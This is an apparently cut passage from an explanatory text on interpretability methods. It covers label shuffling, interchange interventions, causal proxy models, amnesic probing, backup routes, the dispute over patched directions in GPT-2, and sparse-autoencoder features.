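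LOREN's agreement score left this question open, but a developer could test it by changing a phrase label. For the claim that the Golden Spoon serves noodles, the developer would change "noodles" from refuted to supported and rerun only the verdict network. The developer would have to stop LOREN from recomputing the phrase labels, because its next round would overwrite the change. Under LOREN's rules, the claim should then count as supported. If the network took its answer from the global vector, the claim would still come out as refuted.

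Shuffling does the same for a whole test set. Each document keeps its text but receives the labels of another document chosen at random, and the developer measures how far accuracy falls. Suppose the model with the side path classifies 1,000 reviews correctly, half of them favourable. Shuffling z gives about 500 reviews the wrong label but leaves accuracy at 100 percent. Shuffling g lowers accuracy to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Jain and Wallace ran a similar experiment with attention weights, but they shuffled the weights within a text.

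If accuracy falls when the developer shuffles labels between documents, the labels matter overall, but the test doesn't show which predictions depended on them. Moving a document's complete set of labels to another document keeps combinations that really occur, but both documents must have the same number of sentences. Shuffling each label separately is easier but may produce combinations that no document would have.

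### Swapping in values from another text

Many intermediate values are vectors with no obvious opposite, so a developer can't flip them. An *interchange intervention* replaces the value with the one the network computes for a second input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers and the hypothesis that one location in it holds the sum of the first two.

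To test this, the researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and store the value at that location. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, replacing the value there with the stored one. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. If the output stays at 6, the network doesn't use the location, even if a probe can recover the sum from it accurately. An output of 15 would suggest that the location holds the sum of all three numbers. The swap tests both whether a value matters and what it represents, if the hypothesis predicts an exact result for each pair of inputs.

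*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches that prediction. The paper applied the method to artificial inference problems, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A BERT-based model solved 88 percent of them and partly followed the step-by-step logic used to generate the answers. A recurrent network solved 46 percent and showed no sign of doing so.

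*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) mentions two limits of the measure. Testing every pair would take too long, so researchers usually test a random sample and can miss rare exceptions. The measure also assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the network, which may not be true of real networks. If the numbers that encode "service" also encode some of "food", swapping "service" also swaps part of "food".

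### Training a review classifier to pass the test

Developers can also train a classifier until such swaps work. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this for the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They copied a trained rating classifier and reserved four slots in the copy, for food, service, noise and ambience. In the BERT version, each slot has 192 numbers.

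During training, the copy processes one review while the contents of its service slot come from another, say one with bad service. The copy is trained to predict what the original classifier predicts for a version of the first review that a crowdworker has edited to make the service bad. Only the slot gives the copy information about this change, so the copy learns to store in it whatever matters about the service. The copy is also trained to match the original's predictions on unchanged reviews.

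The test was to estimate how the original classifier's output would change after a crowdworker's edit. For a classifier based on GPT-2, the average distance between the estimated and real change was 0.41 for the copy and 0.61 for a method called S-Learner. S-Learner predicts a label for each of the four concepts, sets one of them by hand, and calculates the rating from the labels alone. It is a strict chain, so its labels determine its output. But S-Learner is only a substitute for the original classifier, and a faithful explanation of S-Learner was a rather poor explanation of the original.

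A developer can avoid this gap by deploying the copy instead of the original. When the copy explained its own predictions, the error fell to 0.36. The copy's macro-F1 on ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the original.

They also trained a version without swaps, in which each slot only had to predict its concept's label. In one of their example reviews, the reviewer complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. The table shows how much each slot contributed to a favourable rating.

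| Training | Noise | Ambience | Food | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots predict the labels | +0.31 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Slots have to work when swapped | −0.98 | −0.24 | +1.11 | +1.16 |

With label training alone, the noise slot counted in the restaurant's favour despite the complaint about the music. The slot presumably contained the label "noise: negative", since the model had been trained on such labels, but the later layers didn't use it that way. This is only one review, and the better version also wrongly attributed "delicious" partly to the service, but it illustrates why training a model to produce sensible labels doesn't make it use them. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the same kind of training to explain classifiers that combine text with other inputs, and adds a penalty when the classifier and the model that explains it respond differently to a swap.

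### Removing a property from an embedding

Some properties are spread over an embedding rather than held in a slot of their own. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses such a property by erasing it. They train a linear probe to predict the property, then remove the directions the probe relies on from every embedding. For example, if the probe uses only the first number, (2, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). They train a new probe on the resulting embeddings and repeat until the probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common value. Finally, they run the rest of the model on the cleaned embeddings.

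The model, BERT, had to predict each word of a text from that word's final embedding. With no directions removed, it predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly. All figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Most common value | Probe | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
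| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The probe predicted where phrases begin and end far better than chance, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can find in it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property hurt word prediction, although six is a small sample.

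Removing random directions is an important control because any damage to an embedding can hurt the model. For grammatical relations, the method had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was nearly as harmful, so we can learn little about grammar from that result. The evidence for parts of speech is much better because random removal preserved much more accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues used another control to check whether the method removed too much. They gave the erased property back as an explicit label and retrained the final layer. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.26 percent, so the loss of that property can account for the drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.78 percent, so the method had evidently removed other information too.

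The finding about phrases also depends on the setting. BERT could see the words it was predicting, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy started at 57.71 percent. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.19, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.27. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess. It may also have used them in earlier layers, as the paper suggests, and a test on the last layer can't reveal that. The method also doesn't remove information that only a nonlinear probe could recover.

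### Combinations that never occur

An intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce. In the example with the side path, z and g never differ in real reviews, so training never determined what the model should do when they do. Suppose its formula had a further term:

L = 0.4z + 2.0g − 2.5 × (1 − zg)

When z and g are equal, zg is 1 and the extra term is zero, so predictions on real reviews do not change. When they differ, the term is −5. Changing the label of a complaint to +1 now lowers the probability of "favourable" from 0.083 to about 0.001. Changing the label of a favourable review to −1 lowers it from 0.917 to 0.03 and reverses the prediction. A developer who tried only the second change would conclude that the label was decisive, although most of the effect comes from the mismatch between z and g.

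This is the same problem that deleting words causes, but it occurs inside the model. Swapping in values from real texts helps because the model has produced each value before, but the combination of that value with the rest of the text can still be new. It seems sensible to test changes in both directions and to use values from several source texts. If the effects of raising and lowering a label are inconsistent, the mismatch between the new value and the rest of the text may be responsible.

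### Backup routes

The opposite error is to conclude that a label doesn't matter when the model has a replacement for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studies this kind of self-repair in language models, where later components that are normally inactive take over when researchers disable an earlier one. A review classifier might rely on its service label but have a later layer that detects words like "rude" whenever the label is close to zero. Setting the label to zero would then barely change the prediction. Setting it to the opposite value would not trigger the replacement, so the prediction would change. Retraining a classifier without its latent tree has the same problem.

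A developer can also look for a backup directly by disabling the label in two separate runs. In the first, the developer holds all later components at their old values and recomputes only the final sum. In the second, the later components respond normally. If the log-odds fall by 2.0 in the first run and 0.3 in the second, the later components have made up for 1.7 of the drop.

### The dispute over patched directions

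Researchers often don't know where a model stores a variable, so they use optimisation to search the embedding space for a direction that changes the output in the desired way when they patch it. *Patching* a direction means replacing only the part of a vector that lies along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

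Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. For the input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first value doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third passes information about the input to the output. We can patch the direction that points equally along the first and second values from input 5 into input 1. The two inputs differ along this direction because their first values differ. The patch raises the first and second values by 2 each, from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

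The patch works perfectly without changing the value the model uses to produce its output. It uses a difference in a disconnected value to activate a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion. They looked for it in GPT-2 on sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", which should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first.

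The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name falls, measured in log-odds. A fall of 100 percent means that the preference has disappeared. The feed-forward layer processes each word's vector separately. The residual stream is the main vector, to which every layer adds its results.

| What they patched | Fall in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
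| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward layer has 3,072 values, which a matrix reduces to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output. A search in this layer therefore has many ways to find an illusory direction. But the direction in the residual stream hardly depends on disconnected dimensions, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the model really uses it.

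Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for what they see as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many values. They also think the evidence is weak, because the feed-forward direction changed only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they would interpret as a failure to find anything. The preference for the right name can fall by half without changing the answer, as when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three with an effect of this size could together reverse it.

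The reply also uses the small network as evidence against the proposed test. The third hidden value carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction would fail the test. But this result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because in such a small network everything that reaches the output lies along a single direction, so the example can't show whether the test works.

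The first row of the table is more informative than either calculation. Patching the whole feed-forward layer did not weaken the preference at all, so the layer probably contributed little to the original answers, even if a single direction in it can change them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could instead contain two parts that both encode the order of the names and normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be common. Someone who only wants to steer the model could still use such a direction, but an explanation of the model's ordinary predictions should probably leave it out.

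In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues advise fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on new ones, because a direction fitted to one pair may only insert the second answer. A developer who sets a displayed sentence score avoids this problem and doesn't have to search for the score, because it is already a specific number in the model.

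### Sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a common way to get candidate labels out of a model that displays none. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

h = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h)

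Here x is the embedding, h is the list of features, and σ is usually the function that sets negative values to zero. Training chooses W, V, b and c so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while few features are active. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that applies sparse autoencoders to text classifiers. In a classifier of news topics, one feature responds to sports statistics. The tool shows passages that activate the feature, the classifier's errors on those texts, and how the feature's value relates to the probability of each class. A user can also check the feature's name by typing in a sentence and seeing whether the feature responds. But the relation to the class probabilities is only an association. Sports statistics appear mostly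 in sports articles, so the feature's value would rise and fall with the probability of the class "sport" even if the classifier relied entirely on team names.

One necessary check is to put the reconstruction back into the model. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps only the largest features, rebuilds the embedding x from them as x̂, and runs the later layers on x̂ to get a prediction. The original model also uses the difference between x and x̂, which the features don't contain. If removing that difference changes the predictions a lot, the features can't be a full explanation, however readable they are.

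Even a good reconstruction doesn't show what any single feature does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) works with a toy model whose true features are known, and points out that matching every learned feature to the right true one is still only a correlation. Its test activates one true feature, sets the matching learned feature to zero and calculates

specificity = fall in the intended output / average change in all the other outputs

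If the intended output falls by 0.8 and the other outputs change by 0.1 on average, the specificity is 8. A value near 1 means that removing the feature changes the other outputs about as much as the intended one.

The same paper points out that researchers who match features by similarity usually ignore the sign, because a feature and its exact opposite contain the same information. But the effect of an intervention depends on the sign. If a feature named "praise" is really the negative of praise, it will still track the sentiment of every review perfectly, but turning it up will make the prediction less favourable.
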